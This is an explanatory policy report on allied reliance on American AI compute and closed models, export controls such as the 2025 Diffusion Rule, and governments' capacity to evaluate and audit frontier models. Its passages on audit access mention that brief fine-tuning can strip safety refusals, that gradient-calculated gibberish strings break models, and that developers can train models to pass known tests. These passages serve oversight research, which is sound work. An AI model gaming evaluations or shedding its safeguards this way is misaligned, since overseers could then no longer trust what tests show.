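# Allied Dependence on American AI Compute and Models, and the Capacity to Oversee Them

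## What allied governments depend on, and what safety testing requires

Governments friendly to the United States, including those of Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the members of the European Union, all depend to some degree on American chips, American data centres and models that American companies own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the strongest frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached), are American, as is Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. These allied governments now also see the models as a matter of public safety. They want to know whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network or make a dangerous pathogen, and to be able to act on the answer.

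That is harder when another country controls what is being examined. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying AI chips, and in June 2026 an order cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. Policy writers usually discuss such events as matters of "AI sovereignty". In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) define it as a range of strategies for making more of a country's own decisions about AI, and they think full independence is out of reach for almost every country. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft help fund the Brookings Institution, which published the paper.) The ability to inspect and restrain foreign systems is narrower than sovereignty, and a country could plausibly have much of it without building its own frontier model.

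### Chips

Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, together with the data centres that hold them. Developers train a model by feeding it text, images and code and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. The leading models are trained on tens of trillions of word fragments, which can take more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Running the finished model to answer each user's question also takes chips. Researchers count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work, and Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all of the leading chips, so the American position depends much more on design, ownership and export law than on factories.

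The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to one widely used set of figures. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses these figures to argue that middle-sized countries should pool their resources and build frontier models together. It cites a May 2025 count of large chip clusters by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. It also reports that the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, while the other six G7 members had 79,000 between them. Both numbers are far below the world total because the count covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of capacity.

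Newer estimates use a different method. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records show where they go next. Using this method, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, in figures dated October 2026, that the United States accounts for 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 and China for about 10%, including the chips that China makes itself. This American share is lower than the earlier 75% because the two estimates count different things, not because the share is declining. The American share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何映辰 (2026), who reported on the release in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

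Estimates of China's share vary for similar reasons. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and counting compute by owner rather than location. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so China's share is larger when compute is measured by power than by performance. American dominance looks more concentrated when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

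The evidence for Europe is thinner. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that writes scenarios of Europe's future with AI, assumes rather than measures a share of roughly 5%, down from the 6 to 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. A comparison of individual sites also suggests that Europe's share is small. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, with Teddy Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less computing power than one cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

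None of these shares measures what a government can control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes activities located in a country from those belonging to firms headquartered there. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnam hosts four, but Vietnamese companies hold only one. Neither location nor ownership establishes government control by itself. An American company's data centre near Frankfurt counts towards the European total, but German officials may have no say over what runs in it.

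### Cloud services

Most users of AI, including public bodies, rent computing from a cloud provider, which owns the machines, runs the software on them and stores the customer's data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to around 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since. The largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. These figures cover all cloud computing, not only AI. Dependence is similar outside Europe. Chatham House, the British policy institute, describes most countries' cloud computing as almost entirely dependent on American providers.

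Many governments have responded by paying for data centres at home. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of 185 "sovereign" AI projects in computing, models and data. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, more than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. A country that moves from an American cloud to its own data centre with American chips still depends on American companies, but mostly when it needs more chips. A cloud provider can end a service overnight, whereas chips already installed keep working even if the supplier refuses the next order.

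### Closed weights

Whoever has the file containing a model's weights can run the model, inspect its internals and alter it. Developers of closed-weight models keep that file to themselves. Customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their questions to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and returns the answers. Everything customers learn from the model comes through the API, and the company running the servers can record the traffic, change the model or cut off access.

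Stanford HAI counted 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Britain, France and Canada had one each. The list is selective, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Developers offered 45 of the year's 95 notable models through an API, the most common form of release. They did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, how much data went into them or how long training took. Allies can download open-weight models and test them on their own computers, but these models trail the best closed ones by some months.

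### Why a hub gives power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* how positions like these give states power over others. Economic networks grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where others already are. If a state has legal authority over a hub and institutions able to use it, the state can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange payments across borders. After September 2001 the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. In AI the hubs are the chip designer, the cloud provider and the company that answers users' queries. Abecassis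 and colleagues, who cite the article, warn that a state with frontier AI could copy sensitive data that foreigners send to its models, or degrade or end their service. Tanner and colleagues report both fears among governments, which have seen from export controls that they could lose essential technology. Some also worry that foreign law could compel a provider to hand over their data. Testers who reach a model through the same connection as customers would also lose access if that connection were closed.

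### Evaluating, auditing and constraining

A state's safety capacity is its ability to evaluate, audit and constrain the AI systems used on its territory. Evaluating a model means testing what it does, for example by giving it a simulated company network to attack and recording how far it gets. Auditing means checking the developer's claims and records, including whether the company ran the tests it reports, what the training data contained, and how the company responded when its own staff found a fault. Much of the research literature uses "audit" for any outside scrutiny, including testing. Constraining means limiting, stopping or correcting a model's use, for example by ordering a company to withdraw it or by switching it off in a ministry. A government can have one of these abilities and lack the others. A state laboratory may evaluate a model well enough to discover a dangerous skill,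 yet have no means of keeping the model off the market.

How much an evaluation or audit can find out depends on what the developer lets the overseer touch.

| Level of access | What the overseer gets | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary queries ("black-box") | Inputs and outputs, as for any customer | Does the model do this harmful thing when someone asks in this way? How does it score on a given test? Do known tricks get past its safeguards? | Does it fail on some input that nobody has tried? Did a refusal come from the model or from a filter around it? |
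| Queries with safeguards removed or reasoning visible | A "helpful-only" variant without the usual refusals, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or the probabilities of its next words | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? What steps did it write down on the way to an answer? | Does the written reasoning match what produced the answer? Would a little retraining bring out further abilities? |
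| Weight access ("white-box") | The ability to read the model's internal activity and to retrain it, on the tester's machines or the developer's | Do attacks calculated from the weights break it? Do suppressed abilities return after retraining? Does it represent a particular fact internally? | What went into the training data? What did the developer know before release? How do customers use the model? |
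| Training records, usage logs and staff ("outside-the-box") | Data, code, internal test results, logs, interviews | Where did a fault come from? Did the developer do what it says it did? What are people using the model for? | What will the model do in a situation that the records do not cover? |

The rows for queries and weights are cumulative, so a tester with the weights can do everything that a tester with queries can. Records are separate, because an overseer with all of the developer's documents could still need to run the model. Researchers classify access slightly differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, puts visible reasoning under partial ("grey-box") access and helpful-only variants under outside-the-box access. For a government laboratory the two are similar in practice, because in both cases it sends queries and the developer must first agree to provide access.

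### Why queries are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for deeper access. It starts from the fact that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so a finite set of queries can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but cannot prove that there are no failures.

Their example is sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With queries alone, the tester can look for slanted replies, but finding none shows only that those particular conversations had no slant. With access to the model's internals, the tester can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent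 the user's politics in a form that could affect its answers. This is better evidence, but it depends on the classifier being able to detect such a signal, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

Access to a model's weights also lets testers mount stronger attacks. They can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. The advantage is clearest for image-recognition systems. Text is made of separate words, so it can't be adjusted as smoothly, and some of the most effective attacks on language models still come from people writing clever prompts. But calculated attacks find different failures, often triggered by strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to type.

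For a security agency, retraining is probably the most important item on the list. Developers teach their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this usually hides an ability without deleting it. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that further training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures. A thief who stole the weights could do the same. An agency that wants to know what a thief could do with the model has to try the retraining itself or rely on the developer's word. Queries are also a weak test because a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

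The paper surveys techniques and shows which tests each level of access permits, but not how often deeper access has caught a danger in a frontier model that queries missed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to the strengths of queries. They produce concrete evidence about the system as people will use it, work regardless of its internal design, and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. On this view, query access is the minimum for an informative audit, and whether an audit needs more depends on the question it has to answer. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither claims that queries can rule out a hidden failure. A government that only wants to know whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice in its own language may need only query access.

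Later work has mostly examined the access testers get in practice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) records some improvement, as recent evaluations let outsiders read the model's reasoning and gave them more time. But outside evaluators still get inconsistent access, information they often cannot verify, and days rather than weeks to work. Time matters as well as the access levels in the table, because a laboratory with three days may not finish even the tests that need only ordinary queries. The paper proposes three standard packages that combine access to the model with information about it. The fullest, which includes complete internal access, would suit models that show a sudden jump in ability, or cases where the release decision depends on the result.

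*Frontier AI Auditing* also lists what developers had granted outsiders by January 2026: testing through the API, some unpublished documents, visible reasoning, helpful-only variants, private assurances from companies on specific claims, and one staff interview. Practice had thus moved from the first row of the table to the second and barely reached the others. Developers still decided whether to grant even basic access.

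### Whether deeper access means handing over the weights

Developers and the US government have reason to object to giving foreigners access to model weights, because the weights might leak. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on a model without taking a copy. The developer can build an interface that lets auditors run almost any procedure on the model, including retraining, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors can also write their tests on a mock version of the model and submit them for the developer to run on the real one, or they can work in a secure room at the developer's site. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors to nuclear facilities, and employs over 300 of them from about 80 countries. Contracts and professional penalties like those that bind financial auditors would cover what the auditors learn about the model.

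The remote interface is the least settled of these options, and Casper and colleagues call the design of such interfaces an open research problem. Some outputs that look harmless would let a clever auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone has to rule on disputed requests. The secure room is simpler, but it is in California, so an ally's inspectors need visas and an invitation, either of which can lapse.

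### Three different lacks

An allied government may be unable to oversee an American model because it lacks chips, access or legal power, and public debate tends to treat these as one problem.

A country can fix a shortage of chips with money, electricity and planning permission. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find that getting a site running quickly matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. A country can use chips to run models whose weights it has, but more chips won't get it the weights of a closed model. A tester who works through an API or in the developer's secure room uses the developer's chips and doesn't need others for that work.

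Access comes from the developer, or from whoever can give the developer orders. An ally can negotiate for it by offering something the company or Washington wants, such as expert testers or a large contract. The company or Washington can later withdraw that access unless a law requires it. Casper and colleagues observe that developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors see when no law requires them to show more.

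Legal power is the authority to demand documents, impose fines or forbid a sale. A parliament can create it in a year or two, even if the country owns no chips, but it has limited force abroad. A fine hurts a company that sells in the country, but an order to hand over a model's weights may have little effect if the weights, the engineers and the courts that could enforce the order are all in the United States. A ban keeps a model away from law-abiding users at home but doesn't stop an attacker abroad from using it against them.

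How far one of these can substitute for another is disputed. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments would think twice about restricting a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute, so owning chips would also bring access. CNAS's finding that national data centres run largely on American technology counts against this, at least for countries that would have to buy their compute from the party they want to bargain with. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 tested the question, because the allies involved lacked different things. Some had money for chips but faced a limit on buying them, one had an expert laboratory whose access depended on goodwill, and the European Union had a statute but no model to apply it to.

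## The 2025 US rule that sorted countries into three tiers

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It was an export control, a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Earlier controls, from October 2022 and October 2023, had mainly targeted China. The new rule covered the whole world, including allies, and applied to the weights of some closed models as well as to chips. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, so its caps never restricted any ally. But the rule specified how much computing power a friendly country could buy, which makes it possible to work out what a capped country could still have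 tested.

### Licences, tiers and caps

By default, the rule required a licence to export an advanced AI chip to any destination, but it relaxed this requirement for most buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences, rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The requirement covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

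The table gives the rule's main terms, based on the copy in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | The most advanced closed weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | The United States and 18 partners. In Europe: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway. Elsewhere: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence and no numerical limit for companies based in the tier | No licence, if the storage site met American security standards |
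| Middle | Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore | Licences normally granted up to a national cap, then refused | Licences normally refused |
| Embargoed | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus Macau | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused |

Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier. Portugal and Greece were left out, as were Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are among Washington's firmest supporters in NATO. Cyprus may have been in the embargoed tier. The law firm Gibson Dunn put it there in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), but Thompson Hine's list doesn't include it. For the first tier, BIS chose governments it thought had already taken steps to prevent "diversion", the resale or smuggling of chips to forbidden buyers.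 *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, infers that friendship was not enough and that the United States wanted partners whose re-export rules and enforcement closely matched its own.

The exemption depended on ownership as well as location, so a Swiss company's data centre in Frankfurt did not qualify even though a German company's did. First-tier buyers also had to certify that, without BIS's permission, they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the tier or rent them to such companies for training the largest closed models.

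The middle tier held about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Each had a cumulative cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until BIS set new figures for later years. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward the cap. A government could double its country's cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

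Small orders did not count towards the cap. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) states that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below this limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

Large data-centre operators could also avoid the cap by applying for authorised status. BIS confirmed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that an authorised company's chips would not count against the host country. A "universal" authorisation let companies based in the first tier place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one country outside that tier and 25% in all such countries together, while American companies had to keep at least half of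 theirs in the United States. A "national" authorisation was open to companies from anywhere except the embargoed tier, but it covered one country at a time. Its quota rose from about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

Operators with national authorisation had to report their chip inventories and current customers to BIS twice a year and let its officials review records on site. They also needed permission to train the largest closed models in a middle-tier country. Poland could have hosted several times its cap through such operators, but BIS might well have known more than Polish regulators about who was using the machines.

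### The control on closed weights

The rule also created a new category of controlled technology for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Harithas places GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at around 10^25, so BIS was aiming at the next generation. Sending such weights to anyone required a licence, with several exceptions. Published weights were not controlled, and neither were the weights of closed models no more capable than the best published model, even if trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in the first tier could receive and hold controlled weights without a licence anywhere outside the embargoed countries, if the site met the security standards. BIS would normally refuse a licence for any recipient based outside the first tier.

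The rule exempted closed models that open-weight models had matched. Because open-weight models lag closed ones by some months, a closed model would have stayed under control for roughly that long. The models under control at any moment would therefore have been the newest and strongest, which are also the ones that safety testers most want to examine.

BIS also claimed authority over closed weights produced anywhere in the world on controlled chips, even if no American had built the model. Gibson Dunn concluded that few advanced closed models would fall outside this control. A French developer that trained a very large closed model in France on Nvidia chips, for example, would have needed an American licence to give the weights to a ministry in Warsaw. BIS would normally have refused, although France and Poland both belong to the European Union. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce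 such claims abroad, or that foreign developers would learn of them.

### A worked example for Poland

Harithas converts the national cap of 790 million TPP into 49,901 H100s, which would have cost roughly $1.25 billion. The chip count is consistent with the figures in the rule. Dividing 790 million by 49,901 gives about 15,830 TPP per chip, which equals 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. This is the H100's usual rating.

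The whole Polish fleet could then perform about 4.9 × 10^19 operations per second in theory. Training runs achieve well under half of that speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, the fleet would perform 2.0 × 10^19 operations per second and take 59 days (5.1 million seconds) to reach 10^26 operations. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve that time. The table applies the same method to the rule's other limits.

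| Fleet | Limit in TPP | H100s | Days for 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One buyer's small orders for a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 1,720 (4.7 years) |
| National cap | 790 million | 49,900 | 59 |
| National cap, doubled by agreement | 1,580 million | 99,800 | 29 |
| One nationally authorised operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9, but only with BIS's permission |

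The cap therefore allowed, in principle, a training run at the rule's own threshold, but Poland would have had to put every chip licensed since January 2025 into one network and use it for a single project for two months, leaving none for its banks, telephone companies or other laboratories. The most advanced models would also have improved in the meantime. BIS set the quotas for national operators at what it judged to be about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. A country limited to the much smaller national cap would have been further behind.

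Harithas argues that the caps would have shrunk as chips improved, since 50,000 H100s equal only 21,987 of Nvidia's later B200s or 13,192 GB300s. This is slightly misleading because the caps limited processing performance, and 13,192 GB300s would have done about as much work as 50,000 H100s. The stronger form of the argument is that, with a fixed allowance, Poland would have fallen further behind each year as companies in the first tier bought better chips without limit.

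### What the limits would have meant for testing

The rule did not stop a Polish safety laboratory from testing a closed model through an API, which would have used the developer's chips. The conditions for authorised operators specifically allowed them to offer API access to models and to rent out chips for running models, unless the United States put equivalent restrictions on computing at home.

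Testing an open-weight model at home takes far fewer chips than the cap allowed. Suppose the model uses a trillion weights for each word fragment it produces. By the usual rule of thumb, each fragment then takes about two trillion operations, so a large test campaign that generates a billion fragments would take about 2 × 10^21. The 1,700 chips from one year's small orders, running at only 10% of their theoretical speed, would finish it in a little over three hours. Retraining takes more computation. If the laboratory used 1% of the 10^26-operation threshold for it, the same chips would need 17 days at 40% utilisation. Removing a model's refusals would take a tiny fraction of that.

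The cap would have started to bind when a country provided AI to the public on a national scale. On the same assumptions, 50,000 H100s could produce about 210 billion word fragments a day, or 5,800 for each of Poland's 37 million people. That is ample for conversation. But an AI agent that writes and tests software can use a million fragments on one task, so the whole country would have had capacity for some 210,000 such tasks a day. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of several. Even so, the caps seem likely to have limited training and large-scale use, but hardly to have limited testing. The one kind of oversight they might have restricted is continuous monitoring, in which a government runs a second model to check everything the first one does, because the computing power it needs grows with use.

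The weight control would have mattered much more to auditors. A British or German government laboratory could have received a controlled model's weights without a licence if the developer agreed and the laboratory met the security standards. These included an annual certificate from an American-accredited assessor, dedicated machines for the weights, a server area without windows, and either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. A Polish laboratory with the same physical security would normally have been refused a licence.

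Inspecting the weights in the developer's secure room might not have solved the problem for Poland. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The Diffusion Rule waived this for permanent employees of organisations based in the first tier. A Polish inspector in California would probably have needed a licence for any work that exposed the weights. The security standards also affected the remote interfaces that Casper and colleagues propose for auditors. If someone could copy the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, closely reviewed API. Such an API could allow ordinary queries or retraining, but it is less clear whether it could have allowed unrestricted study of the model's internal activity.

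In 2025 the practical loss would still have been small. Developers were not offering their weights to foreign governments, as the types of access listed in *Frontier AI Auditing* show, so BIS would have had no licence applications to refuse. The rule would have mattered later, if an ally had persuaded a company to open a model fully. The company's consent would have been enough for 18 partners, but every other country would also have needed the US government's.

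### Reasons and objections

The White House gave security and commercial reasons for the rule. Officials warned that in the wrong hands powerful AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or run mass surveillance, and that countries of concern were already using American-made AI in these ways. For commercial advantage, they also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and to keep the technology from moving offshore. The caps served both aims, since the easiest way for a middle-tier country to get large data centres was to invite an American company to build them.

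BIS included friendly countries to prevent evasion. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS believed that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. They were also renting computing power in foreign data centres, which the existing rules did not prevent. BIS considered model weights riskier still, because anyone who has copied them can send them anywhere at once. Harithas describes the caps as an admission that the United States could not police every buyer, so it tried to reduce the number of surplus chips that might reach China. This is a reasonable argument for tracking chips, but a weaker one for giving Poland the same cap as Yemen, because the same cap would affect smuggling equally only if the two countries' customs services were equally poor.

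Harithas expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent their treatment bitterly, but worried more about how the middle tier would adapt over time. Chinese suppliers could not replace Nvidia in the short term, but middle-tier countries might together build a modest set of chips, clouds and models good enough to reduce their dependence on the United States. They might also favour open-weight models, which the rule did not restrict and which China produced more of than any other country. Defenders of the rule replied that it did little harm, because more than 75% of AI data-centre capacity was already in the first tier. Harithas thinks this overlooks countries such as Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. Harithas also thinks it overlooks how forbidding a country to compete differs from telling it that it is unlikely to win.

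Nobody can check these predictions, because the rule never took practical effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration withdrew its support for the rule amid protests from industry and allied governments.

### A rule on the books that nobody enforced

In a May 2025 announcement, the Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told enforcement staff to ignore it. BIS also promised a formal repeal and a replacement, as Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Both took much longer than companies expected. The department published two versions of the announcement. One described the repeal as "announced" and the other as "initiated", which turned out to be accurate.

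A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the matter at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), it found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Commerce had told the GAO that it had only begun the repeal process. The GAO also decided that the department's promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

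BIS tried once to replace the rule. It sent a regulation titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). For 18 months, then, allied buyers could in practice ignore their national caps only because of a press release. The older controls on China meanwhile stayed in force. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that companies with Chinese parents still needed licences wherever they were, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces to November 2023.

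### What governs chip exports to allies in late 2026

Commerce formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, as part of a rule on another subject. The repeal removes the tiers, the caps and the category for model weights. Poland and Switzerland can again buy advanced chips without an individual licence in ordinary cases, as Germany can. Commerce put the new rule into force without the usual advance consultation and is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

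The new rule mainly targets remote access. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries. The agency had stated in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). (The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models raised a similar question about using a model over the internet.) The new rule narrows that position. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (equivalent to about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

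This rule affects allied data centres differently from the caps. A Polish operator can buy as many chips as it can afford, but it has to know who owns its customers. The rule also covers chips already installed if the operator later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule does not limit how a Polish laboratory tests models on Polish machines.

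The new rule tightens controls on some friendly countries by adding a licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The United States designates both Brazil and Thailand as major non-NATO allies. Companies with American parents are exempt from the new requirement if the exporter reports the sale, so Amazon can expand in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean competitor can. The Diffusion Rule had favoured American operators in much the same way.

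Outside the licensing system, the Trump administration has favoured export promotion and deals with individual countries over general limits. It negotiated large chip sales directly with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which had both been in the middle tier. In August 2026 the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026). A deal with one country can give it more chips than a cap would have allowed, but is harder for other allies to plan around than a published limit.

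The largest effort is the American AI Exports Program, which promotes American AI systems in foreign markets. By July 2026 the government had received 78 applications to take part, three times what officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November it chose 33 groups of companies, anchored by 19 firms that include Microsoft and IBM, as the Free Press Journal reported in *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). The groups get priority in export reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Commerce Department's new term for AI.)

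Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. They want the US government to use it as a tool of economic diplomacy. Faster export reviews get chips to a buying government sooner, but they don't give it any right to inspect the models that run on them. A government that wants that right would have to negotiate it before signing a deal.

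### Checking where chips are

Congress has been considering whether to require chips to report their location. Applicants for national authorisation under the Diffusion Rule already had to show that they could verify that their chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. In this method, a server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Warsaw within two milliseconds, round trip, is at most about 200 kilometres of cable away. A smuggler cannot shorten the delay, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Poland unless someone has extracted its key.

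The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such a check on exported AI chips. The bill's options include signals, site inspections and company statements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The only evidence is Foster's account of the conversations, since Nvidia put nothing in writing.

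The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections. An operator that can predict the date of an inspection can move the chips back beforehand. In mid-November the bill was one of three on chip security that negotiators were considering for the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

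The March version covers chips sent "to or within a foreign country", and that provision has no general exemption for allies. A data centre in Britain or Japan would therefore have to accept the checks too. A location signal need not reveal what a chip is computing, so an ally could accept one without exposing its safety tests. Site inspections could be more intrusive, depending on what inspectors are allowed to look at besides serial numbers.

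## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models

The chip rules of 2025 and 2026 mostly left allied users free to query American models over the internet, but in June 2026 those users lost access to two of the strongest models on the market for 18 days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Diffusion Rule had exempted 18 close partners from most of its limits, but the June order exempted no country, so Britain and Japan faced the same licence requirement as Russia.

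### The three models and the executive order of 2 June

Anthropic released its first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The model had found thousands of software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited access to organisations that would use the model to repair their own systems. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 200 organisations had access, including the US government.

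On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale, with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking or dangerous biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it went to users who already had Mythos Preview. News reports often call all three models "Mythos", which makes it hard to tell who lost access to which model.

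On 2 June, a week before the release, an executive order set up a voluntary system for testing new models. Developers could give the US government access for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use, according to S&P Global (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that lobbying had cut the period from 90 days.

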